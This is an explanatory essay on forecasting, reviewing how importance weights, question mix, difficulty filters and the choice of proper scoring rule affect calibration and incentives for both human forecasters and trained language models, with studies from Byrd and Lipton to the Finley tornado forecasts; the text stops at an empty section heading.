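For several years, some evidence suggested that weights hardly mattered in deep learning. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. Byrd and Lipton took a majority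 vote of nine runs for each weighting, and the votes for different weightings agreed on 82% of test images. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

The networks were large enough to classify every training image correctly, so they didn't have to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps) eventually finds the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. This can take a very long time, because their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so it halves between a thousand steps and a million. If no boundary separates the classes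 perfectly, the weights do determine the final solution.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argued that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Under the log score, the penalty on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident, so the few examples nearest the boundary eventually dominate, and multiplying their penalties by a constant makes no difference. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with the weighted log score. Their goal was to predict the right class, so this is little evidence of whether the loss would give good probabilities.

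Despite these results, weights can still affect a forecasting model. A network that has separated its training data gives nearly 100% to whatever happened in every past question. If the events really had a 60% chance, the network has memorised random outcomes instead of learning that probability. Developers who want calibrated probabilities have to prevent this by stopping early or penalising large parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights do matter under those conditions. For example, people usually trained the language model BERT for three or four passes on a new task, while networks with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Removing examples of one class also changed the final network, even though weighting the loss to compensate did not. So the question mix can affect a network even when explicit weights do not.

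Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how weighting affects what a network has learned partway through training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it improved on both pairs at a similar pace and had largely learned all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without these weights. In the experiment, however, stopping at step 100 gives a different network depending on the weights.

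### Language models

Language models are trained on much of their text only once, so training stops long before the weights would cease to matter. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens (word fragments) of general-knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics. They changed the order of the text, or how much errors on mathematics counted, but kept the amount of each kind of text the same. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

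| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Mixed, errors on mathematics count double | 32.3 | 38.6 |

Doubling the weight on mathematics raised that score by 11 points and the knowledge score, MMLU, by 0.9. Most of the results come from single training runs, so the MMLU gain could be chance, but the mathematics gain is probably too large for that. Still larger weights kept improving mathematics but eventually reduced the knowledge score, so the usual trade-off does appear, though not at equal weights. The result also means that the number of examples and the weight on each are separate choices, which a developer ties together by adjusting only the question mix.

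A low weight can prevent almost all learning, not just slow it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, training for 16 times as long hardly helped, even though the model saw each biography about 3,000 times.

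Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its average loss most per unit of capacity. While the biographies are a small share of the mix, storing web text reduces the loss more, so the model stores almost no biographies. Larger models start storing them at a smaller share. One remedy was to discard some biographies at random and show the model the rest more often, which increased the number it stored.

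Biographies are arbitrary facts, and knowing one doesn't help with learning another. Forecasting skill probably carries over between topics better than that, so a model trained on few election questions may still have some skill at forecasting elections. But Gu and colleagues found the same thresholds in a reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

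Choosing weights from small-scale experiments is also risky. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the ranking of text sources by importance reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. A developer with only a few election questions can't make up for the shortage by repeating them indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found diminishing returns from repeated data, though larger models benefited more from it.

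### Where a forecaster spends time

People choose what to research, and a forecaster who wants the best aggregate score should spend the next hour on the question where

weight × expected improvement in score per hour

is highest. A heavily weighted question can still be a poor use of time if nobody can learn much about it, and a lightly weighted one can be worth ten minutes if the answer is in a public database.

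When each extra hour helps less than the last, effort rises more slowly than weight. Suppose a forecaster estimates each probability by running a simulation n times and reporting the share of runs in which the event happens. Sampling noise then adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score. With a fixed total number of runs, the best n for each question is proportional to √(wp(1 − p)). A question with nine times the weight of another and the same p should therefore get three times as many runs.

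*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) analyses a similar problem in which the forecaster pays for every observation. A coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Before stating the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow, the forecaster can flip it as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip. Strictly proper scores differ in how many flips they make worthwhile.

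Let R(p) be the expected score, with higher being better, of an honest forecaster who knows p. Each flip moves the forecaster's estimate a little, up or down, and the average gain from these movements depends on how sharply R curves. After n flips, Neyman and colleagues show, one more is worth about R″(p)p(1 − p)/(2n²). The forecaster stops when this falls to c, which gives

n ≈ √(p(1 − p)R″(p) / (2c))

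For the Brier score, R″ is 2. If p is 0.5 and each flip carries a penalty of 0.0001 points, the forecaster flips about 50 times and has a typical error of 7 percentage points. Multiplying the question's weight by 16 multiplies R″ by 16 but the number of flips by only four, which halves the typical error. Raising a question's weight is therefore a rather weak way to get more precision on a question the forecaster is already working on.

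The formula also shows that a scoring rule has its own built-in weighting. Under the Brier score, the forecaster flips about a fifth as often for an event with a 1% chance as for one with a 50% chance. Under the log score, R″ is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the forecaster flips equally often for both.

To compare scoring rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues rescale them so that someone who knows nothing earns 0 and someone who knows p exactly earns 1 on average. They then derive an index of the forecaster's expected error when flips are cheap:

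∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/R″(x))^(ℓ/4) dx

A lower index is better, with ℓ = 1 for average absolute error and ℓ = 2 for average squared error. For squared error, the index is about 2% above the lowest possible value under the log score and about 12% above it under the Brier score. If this model is roughly right, an organiser who already uses either score has little to gain by looking for a better one.

### When many questions share one prize

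The incentives are worse if effort is all or nothing and the total reward is capped, as with a grade out of 100. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* after standard scores failed to motivate students grading each other's work. Suppose a student predicts the teacher's yes-or-no marks on 20 criteria, each equally likely to be yes or no. Reading the work carefully reveals each mark with a probability of 1/20, so the student learns one mark on average.

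If the grade is the average of 20 separate scores between 0 and 1, learning one mark raises that criterion's expected score from 0.5 to 1 and the grade by 0.025. Careful reading therefore raises the grade by about 0.025 on average, which may not be enough to make the student read. If the student can instead choose, after reading, which criterion counts, careful reading raises the expected grade by 0.32, because there is a 64% chance of learning at least one mark. As the number of criteria n grows, the incentive from averaging shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the incentive from letting the student choose stays roughly constant.

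When the student chooses, the other 19 predictions don't affect the grade, so the student has no reason to make them carefully. Adding a small ordinary strictly proper score for every criterion would make honesty strictly optimal again, but would add little incentive to work on those predictions.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) lets the student decide separately whether to work on each question. If the work takes effort cᵢ and reveals the answer with probability pᵢ, a score for that question alone must have a maximum of at least 2cᵢ/pᵢ to motivate the work. With an effort of 0.05 and a 25% chance of success, the maximum must be at least 0.4. If the total grade can't exceed 1, separate scores can motivate work on only two such questions.

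A threshold rule can do better by giving full marks to a student who answers at least one question correctly and none incorrectly, with blanks allowed. In this example, a student who chooses the questions before starting will work on four, because the fourth still adds 0.053 to the expected grade, while a fifth would add only 0.040, too little to justify the work.

Finding the best rule in general is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of two simple rules, a threshold rule or a sum of separate scores with upper and lower limits, always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. That guarantee is far too weak to justify using either rule in an actual contest. The more useful lesson is that fair weights can still leave each question worth too little for anyone to research.

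### Requiring calibration within every group

Forecasts can be made less dependent on the mix by requiring calibration separately within many groups of questions, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, to protect groups of people from discriminatory predictions. Roughly, a forecaster is α-multicalibrated if, for every group on a list and every probability v that the forecaster uses, the share of events that happen among the group's questions given probability v is within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

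A simple procedure achieves this. It starts with any set of forecasts and finds a group and a stated probability where the forecast differs from the actual frequency by more than α. It then shifts those forecasts to close the gap, and repeats until no such gap remains. Correcting the forecasts on a share μ of all questions lowers the average Brier score by at least μα². The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end, although it may take very long if some groups are tiny. The 2017 paper proves that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

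If each size of lead in the polling example had its own group, the procedure would correct all three forecasts. It would also correct the earlier forecaster's 70%, which was too low for elections and too high for wars. If the groups don't overlap, a forecaster who is calibrated in every group stays calibrated however an organiser reweights the groups, because any weighted average of frequencies close to 70% is also close to 70%.

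Multicalibration can help with A and B only if the forecaster sees something that distinguishes them, since no single report can be right for both. It also doesn't require research. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart and always says 90% for A and 60% for B passes the test, even if an hour's reading would show which A questions will resolve no.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. Detecting a 5-point gap near 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 resolved questions. Checking 20 separate groups across ten ranges of probability could therefore take up to 80,000 questions, while many forecasting tests have a few hundred. Overlapping groups need fewer, because one question can count in several of them, but a typical tournament could probably check only a handful of broad groups.

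### Training for the worst-scoring group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst group's average. It chooses the model that minimises

max over groups k of (average loss in group k)

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each group has a weight g_k. After every round of training, the algorithm multiplies g_k by exp(ν × the group's current loss), where ν sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups with high losses therefore count more and more. If the loss is convex, so that it has no misleading local minimum, and ν is small enough, the worst group's loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√t after t rounds.

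The results can be good when a network does badly on a group it could have learned. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in the worst group's accuracy on two image tasks and one language task, with high average accuracy. The gains also required stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters. Without these measures, the networks fitted every group's training data perfectly, which left no worst group to improve, and then did badly on new examples from some groups.

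Zhai and colleagues proved that this failure occurs generally in very wide networks trained with squared error. Any method that only reweights examples, including group DRO, ends up with a result close to that of ordinary training if the weights settle at positive values and training continues long enough. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

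A further problem in forecasting is that some groups have high losses that no model could avoid. In the example with A and B, the Brier score on B can't be better than 0.24, even for a forecaster who knows the chance is 60%. Reporting 60% on every question scores 0.18 on A, so B is still the worst group, and group DRO chooses 60% for both. That forecast no longer depends on the mix, but it is 30 percentage points too low for A. When 80% of the questions are of kind A, its average score is 0.192, worse than the 0.134 from the ordinary compromise.

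If the trainer subtracts each group's unavoidable loss first, the best report is 75%, which is 15 points from the truth for both groups. This is a more sensible compromise, but nobody can observe the unavoidable loss directly. A trainer might use the crowd's score on the same questions instead, but the result would then depend on how well the crowd forecast each group.

Scoring people on their worst category can also make honesty suboptimal, because the outcomes partly determine which category counts. In the extreme case, there are two categories with one question each, and the forecaster believes the events are independent and each has a 90% chance. Under the Brier score, the best report on both questions is 81%, the chance that both events happen. With many questions per category, luck has less effect on which category is worst, but the forecaster then has a reason to spend all their research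 time on that category, even if its questions are close to coin flips and research hardly helps.

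## What do easy and hard questions teach about confidence?

A question can be hard because few people answer it correctly, because its true probability is close to 50%, or because the evidence that would settle it takes a lot of work to find. A question is often hard in only one of these ways. Many people get wrong whether New York or Rome is farther north (it is Rome), though the answer is certain and anyone can check it on a map in seconds. The probability that a coin lands heads is about 50%, and research doesn't help predict the toss. Someone who reads a 400-page filing may have little doubt about whether a merger will go through, but reading it is a lot of work.

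Each kind of difficulty calls for a different response. Someone who keeps facing questions like the one about Rome should trust their first impression less. Someone facing a coin toss should forecast 50% and spend no more time on it, and someone facing the merger should read the filing. A bad aggregate score on "hard questions" doesn't show which of these the forecaster needs to do.

### The hard-easy effect

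Psychologists have mostly used the first meaning, the share of people who answer correctly. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then state how likely they are to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their overconfidence is their average stated probability minus the share of their answers that are correct. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

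On one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's hard sets, people answered 61.7% of the 50 questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 75%. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, gave the same questions to 175 other people, who had to sort their answers into three to six piles by confidence before putting a number on each pile. The researchers hoped sorting would make people think harder about how much they knew, but it made almost no difference. The new participants got 59.5% right with an average confidence of 71.6%, and about a fifth of the answers they called certain were wrong.

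Feedback had worked better in earlier studies, but Fischhoff and colleagues worried about what people learned from it. Someone who learns from a hard set that their probability estimates are too high may lower all of them, which helps only if the next set is equally hard. Lowering them could produce "exaggerated underconfidence" on an easy set. The researchers were somewhat reassured by an earlier finding that training carried over modestly to some other tasks.

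The two kinds of question from the previous section show how this could happen. Events of kind A happen 90% of the time and events of kind B 60%, so B is harder in the second sense. Suppose a forecaster can't tell them apart and always says 80%. After feedback on a mix that is mostly B, the forecaster switches to 66%.

| Mix | Share that happen | Always saying 80% | Always saying 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
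| 80% A, 20% B | 84% | 4 points underconfident | 18 points underconfident |
| 20% A, 80% B | 66% | 14 points overconfident | Calibrated |

The forecaster who says 80% shows a hard-easy effect even though nothing about them changes between the two mixes. The feedback improves their expected Brier score by 0.020 on the hard mix and worsens it by 0.031 on the easy one.

Moving from easy to hard tasks can make people overconfident. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015) ran a double-or-quits game in which the tasks got steadily harder. On average, participants became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

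### Did experimenters choose misleading questions?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that overconfidence on quizzes came from how the questions were chosen. When people don't know an answer, they rely on cues. For example, if only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team, feel about 91% confident and be calibrated across all such pairs. But quiz writers like exceptions, and are much more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. If the football cue fails in half of the quiz's pairs, the same person will be overconfident by 41 points.

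To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One was an ordinary set of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 West German cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On the ordinary set, the students got 52.9% right with an average confidence of 66.7%. On the city questions, they got about 72% right, and their overconfidence was close to zero. When students said they were 100% sure, they were right 72% of the time on the ordinary set and 91% on the cities.

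After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the ordinary set their estimates were only about one too low on average, even though their confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the city questions their estimates were about nine too low, at roughly 27 when the true figure was 36. They would have scored about 27 on an ordinary quiz. So the students seem to have learned how confident to be in single answers from cities as they are in the world, and how to estimate a total from the quizzes they had taken before.

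In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference. Juslin and colleagues tried to settle this by collecting results from 95 groups that had answered questions chosen by experimenters and 35 groups that had answered questions sampled at random from a defined domain.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
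|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by experimenters | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Random samples | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
| Chosen, matched hard sets | – | 65% | 10 points |
| Random, matched hard sets | – | 65% | 5 points |

Griffin and Tversky were partly right. Among question sets of equal difficulty, random sampling halved the overconfidence. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the matched comparison includes only 12 random samples, from studies that also differed in other ways.

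Questions in forecasting tournaments aren't random samples either. Organisers choose questions that people find interesting and disagree about, which leaves out most cases where the usual cues work. A forecaster whose confidence suits the world at large may therefore look overconfident in a tournament. If they learn to correct for that, they may become underconfident about ordinary events.

### How much of the effect is an artefact?

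Even the 5 points may not reflect a fault in anyone's judgment. The confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%, so a group that gets half the questions right can't be underconfident, and a group that gets everything right can't be overconfident. Carelessness in choosing a number also pushes confidence away from the ends of the scale, which looks like overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones.

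Luck is another problem, because the share correct measures difficulty and also enters the calculation of overconfidence. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, puts this in algebra. Let d be the share correct on a test and f the average confidence. Then

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The covariance is negative, which is a hard-easy effect, whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This can happen even if someone is perfectly calibrated on every question. Suppose someone takes many 50-question tests and knows they have a 75% chance of getting each question right. Their score will typically vary by about 6 percentage points through luck alone. They will look 6 points overconfident on a test where they get 69% right and 6 points underconfident on one where they get 81% right.

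Merkle concludes that nearly all judges, good or bad, will show the effect on any realistic test, so we learn nothing about how people form their confidence by finding it. That seems right if we know only that the slope is negative. The size of the slope is still informative, because the typical variation from this kind of luck shrinks as tests get longer, falling to about 2 points with 500 questions.

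Juslin and colleagues tried to remove the effects of luck and of the scale from 17 random samples from their own laboratory. To correct for luck, they split each sample in two and measured difficulty on one part and overconfidence on the other. To correct for the scale, they estimated how much random error people make in choosing a number. A slope of −0.63 means that overconfidence is 6.3 points higher in a set where the percentage of correct answers is 10 points lower.

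| Correction | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| Luck in the share correct | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

They call this near elimination of the effect, which is a bit strong. The 95% interval around the last figure runs from about −0.47 to 0.07, so the true slope could be zero or most of the original. They also caution that applying one correction on top of another can compound mistakes. Still, at least a third of the original slope seems to come from how researchers measured it.

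It is safer to sort question sets by how confident people were than by how many they got right. Sorting by the share correct is a form of sorting by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues warned against for economic forecasts. When Juslin and colleagues sorted by confidence, overconfidence didn't reliably rise or fall with average confidence. It stayed near zero for randomly sampled questions and was higher throughout for questions that experimenters had chosen. This suggests that the way questions are chosen affects overconfidence more than their difficulty does.

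### Training on questions the crowd hasn't settled

Developers who train forecasting models also choose their questions, often by difficulty. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket. The model searched the web for evidence that predated a cutoff 7 to 90 days before each question resolved, and its reward was one minus the Brier score. The researchers kept only questions with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90 at the cutoff. These questions are "hard" in the second sense, with the market price used as an estimate of the true probability.

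There are good reasons for such a filter. If events priced at 97% happen 97% of the time, a developer needs about 33 of them, on average, to see one that doesn't happen. GRPO also learns only from differences between a model's answers to the same question, and those answers may differ little when the correct one is obvious.

Afifi and colleagues tested the result on 265 later questions that had passed the same filter. They also reported results for 104 "undecided" questions, priced between 0.30 and 0.70. The table gives average Brier scores, counting each question a model declined to answer as 0.25.

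| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 undecided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Three other models from Anthropic and Google scored worse, between 0.273 and 0.286 on the full set. The trained model scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost about 5% as much to run. Its lead on the full set is only 0.002, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.006 if the two models' scores on a single question typically differed by 0.1. Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always said 50%.

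The lead grows to 0.007 on the undecided questions, and Afifi and colleagues take this as a sign that training helps most when forecasts depend on the model's own research. But the lead could also come from forecasts that are closer to 50%. On questions that are coin tosses, a forecaster who is always 15.5 points away from 50% scores 0.274, and one who is always 17.6 points away scores 0.281. Moving forecasts about 2 points closer to 50% would therefore be enough to produce the whole lead, with no better evidence. The model's search attempts also fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question after training. It may have wasted fewer searches, as Afifi and colleagues suggest, but the drop doesn't look like a sign that it learned to look for evidence that is hard to find.

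The improvement in calibration is clearer. The expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 after training, and by a similar proportion in two variants, one where the model could see the market price and one where it couldn't search. The figures from before and after training aren't quite comparable, because each covers only the questions the model answered, which were 79% of the total for the untrained model and nearly all for the trained one.

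These results don't show whether the model would be calibrated on the questions the filter removed, and there is reason to think it might not be. The filter depends on the market price, which Afifi and colleagues hid from the model in the main experiment. Suppose the evidence the model can find looks equally one-sided on 100 questions. On 70 of them the price is above 0.90 and 98% resolve yes, while on the other 30 the price is lower and 80% resolve yes. The right forecast for all 100 is about 93%, but a model trained on only the 30 will learn to forecast 80%. It would look calibrated on any test with the same filter but be 13 points underconfident without it. Checking this would require training a second model on the same number of questions without the price filter, then testing both models on questions the filter keeps and questions it removes.

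### Removing questions that are easy for the wrong reason

The curation behind OpenForecaster 8B had a different aim. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes how one language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and another helped cut them to 52,183. The filters removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer, questions about the past and questions with numerical answers. They also removed leaked answers, which appeared in the text of more than 40% of the questions left at that stage, despite instructions to avoid this.

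Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with leaks removed improved it, and training on only 10,000 questions with all the filters applied improved it more. *Curating the Future*, the conference version of the paper, attributes the decline to shortcuts. When a question contains its own answer, a model can learn to be confident by finding the answer in the text, but this doesn't help it later because real forecasting questions don't contain their answers. These results are good evidence for checking the quality of questions, but they aren't evidence about difficulty, because the filters didn't select for difficulty and the fully filtered set was also smaller.

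Another comparison in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* comes closer to varying difficulty. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, while the untrained model got only 19.3% of open-ended questions right. The researchers trained copies of the model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended ones, or 10,000 of each. On the open-ended score below, higher is better, and giving an answer no probability scores 0.

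| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 |

Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but training on the other two mixes did. Skill and calibration carried over poorly between the formats in both directions. Since the two sets of questions also differed in source and topic, difficulty may explain little of this.

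A score for open-ended questions can also give hard ones very little weight without anyone intending it. Suppose the model gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is 2pq − q², which reaches its maximum of p² when the model reports q = p. Better research that raises p from 5% to 10% therefore adds 0.0075 to the expected score, while research that raises it from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525, seven times as much. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. Such answers are honest, but they give the model no practice at guessing on hard questions.

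The remedy was to add one point for every correct answer. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so reporting q = p is still best, but the expected score is now p + p². The same two improvements are now worth 0.0575 and 0.1025, so the second is worth less than twice as much as the first. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without making the original score worse.

### Keeping a balance of right and wrong answers

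A developer may also choose hard questions to get enough wrong answers to train on. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that another model's answer to a given question is correct. They preferred benchmarks on which strong models get between 20% and 80% of questions right, which applies the first meaning of "hard" to models instead of people. If a model is right 98% of the time, 1,000 answers include only 20 errors to learn from. Partly for this reason, more than half of their 20 benchmarks involve images, where strong models still often make mistakes.

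Pinocchio learned to rank answers well, and the ranking carried over to other models. On new answers from the seven models that had supplied its training data, it had an 86% chance of giving a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The average was 81% for thirteen models that had not supplied training data.

Pinocchio's probabilities carried over much less well. The expected calibration error was about 0.13 on new answers from four of the models in the training data, but between 0.21 and 0.30 on four openly available models outside it. Hayes and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but several of the four outside models are small or old and probably get fewer questions right. Pinocchio may therefore have been like the forecaster who says 80% and moves from a mix that is mostly A to one that is mostly B.

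The repair took only 100 labelled answers from each new model. Hayes and colleagues used them to fit a curve that converts Pinocchio's probabilities into better ones, and the average error fell from 0.26 to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the type of curve. A developer who trains on a filtered set of questions could do the same with a small random sample of the questions users ask. The curve would suit only that mix of questions, so the developer would have to refit it if users began asking harder ones.

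## How does a score treat rare events?

A forecaster can be right nearly all the time about tornadoes by never predicting one. In July 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He gave the counts for each month and measured success by the percentage of forecasts that came true, which was usually above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the counts in a single table.

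| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

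But Finley did know something. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had stated those two probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for someone who always gave the base rate of 1.8%. (This flatters Finley slightly, because the two probabilities come from the same data.)

The percentage of correct forecasts hides this knowledge because it counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. This weighting suits only people who would take shelter when the chance of a tornado exceeds 50%. Someone who would take shelter at 10% must consider a missed tornado nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the penalty is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss, the total is 72 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.9 = 27.9 for acting on Finley's forecasts and 51 × 0.9 = 45.9 for never taking shelter. Acting on the forecasts is better than never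 or always taking shelter for anyone whose threshold is between 0.9% and 28%.

### A score is a weighting of thresholds

Every proper score for yes-or-no events adds up costs like these over all possible thresholds. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit versions of this theorem to several earlier authors, including Leonard Savage in 1971 and Mark Schervish in 1989. Suppose that a person with threshold c acts whenever the forecast q is above c. A false alarm costs them c and a miss costs them 1 − c. The score is then

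∫₀¹ ω(c) × (cost to a person with threshold c) dc

where ω(c) is a weight function that is never negative. Honesty is optimal for the same reason as with fixed question weights, since the honest probability leads to the best decision at every threshold and the weights don't depend on the outcome.

A forecaster who believes p and reports a higher number q causes bad decisions only for people with thresholds between p and q. The expected penalty for misreporting is therefore

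∫ₚ^q ω(c)(c − p) dc

For the Brier score, ω(c) is 2 everywhere and the penalty is (q − p)². For the log score, ω(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The table compares two errors of one percentage point.

| True chance | Report | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The two errors count equally under the Brier score, but the log score penalises the error on the rare event about 16 times as much. Which score is better depends on how people will use the forecast. An insurer who mistakes a 2% risk for a 1% risk will collect half of what it needs to pay claims, while mistaking 51% for 50% hardly affects its business. For someone who will act only if the event is more likely than not, the difference between 1% and 2% doesn't matter.

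The weight function is the curvature R″ in the coin-flipping model of Neyman and colleagues. That is why, under the Brier score, their forecaster did much less research on a coin that rarely landed heads.

Buja and colleagues also proposed the Beta family of scores, whose weight functions have the form

ω(c) = c^(α − 1)(1 − c)^(β − 1)

up to a constant factor. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score and α = β = 0 gives the log score. As α and β grow, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β), so an organiser can choose a score for people with a particular threshold. The next table shows the weight at several thresholds, relative to the weight at 50%. It includes the spherical score, which is the probability given to what happened divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

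| Score | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

All five scores are strictly proper, but a forecaster scored with Beta(8,8) loses practically nothing by reporting 5% for an event with a 1% chance. Merkle and Steyvers call such scores "practically non-strict" in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*.

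They also showed that the choice of score can change how forecasters rank. Ten volunteers had forecast the same 21 world events. The volunteer who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score, because a few of that person's very confident forecasts were wrong. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, though the sample was small.

A larger comparison tested 624 volunteers against the crowd's average forecast. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. Under Beta(0.4, 3.45), which puts most of its weight on low thresholds, it beat only 333, or 53%. A "yes" on these questions meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or a new conflict. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but Merkle and Steyvers explain that this came with some bad forecasts when something did. So the claim that a crowd beats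 most of its members, at least on this kind of question, depends on how much the score penalises low forecasts for changes that happen.

### One model trained under five scores

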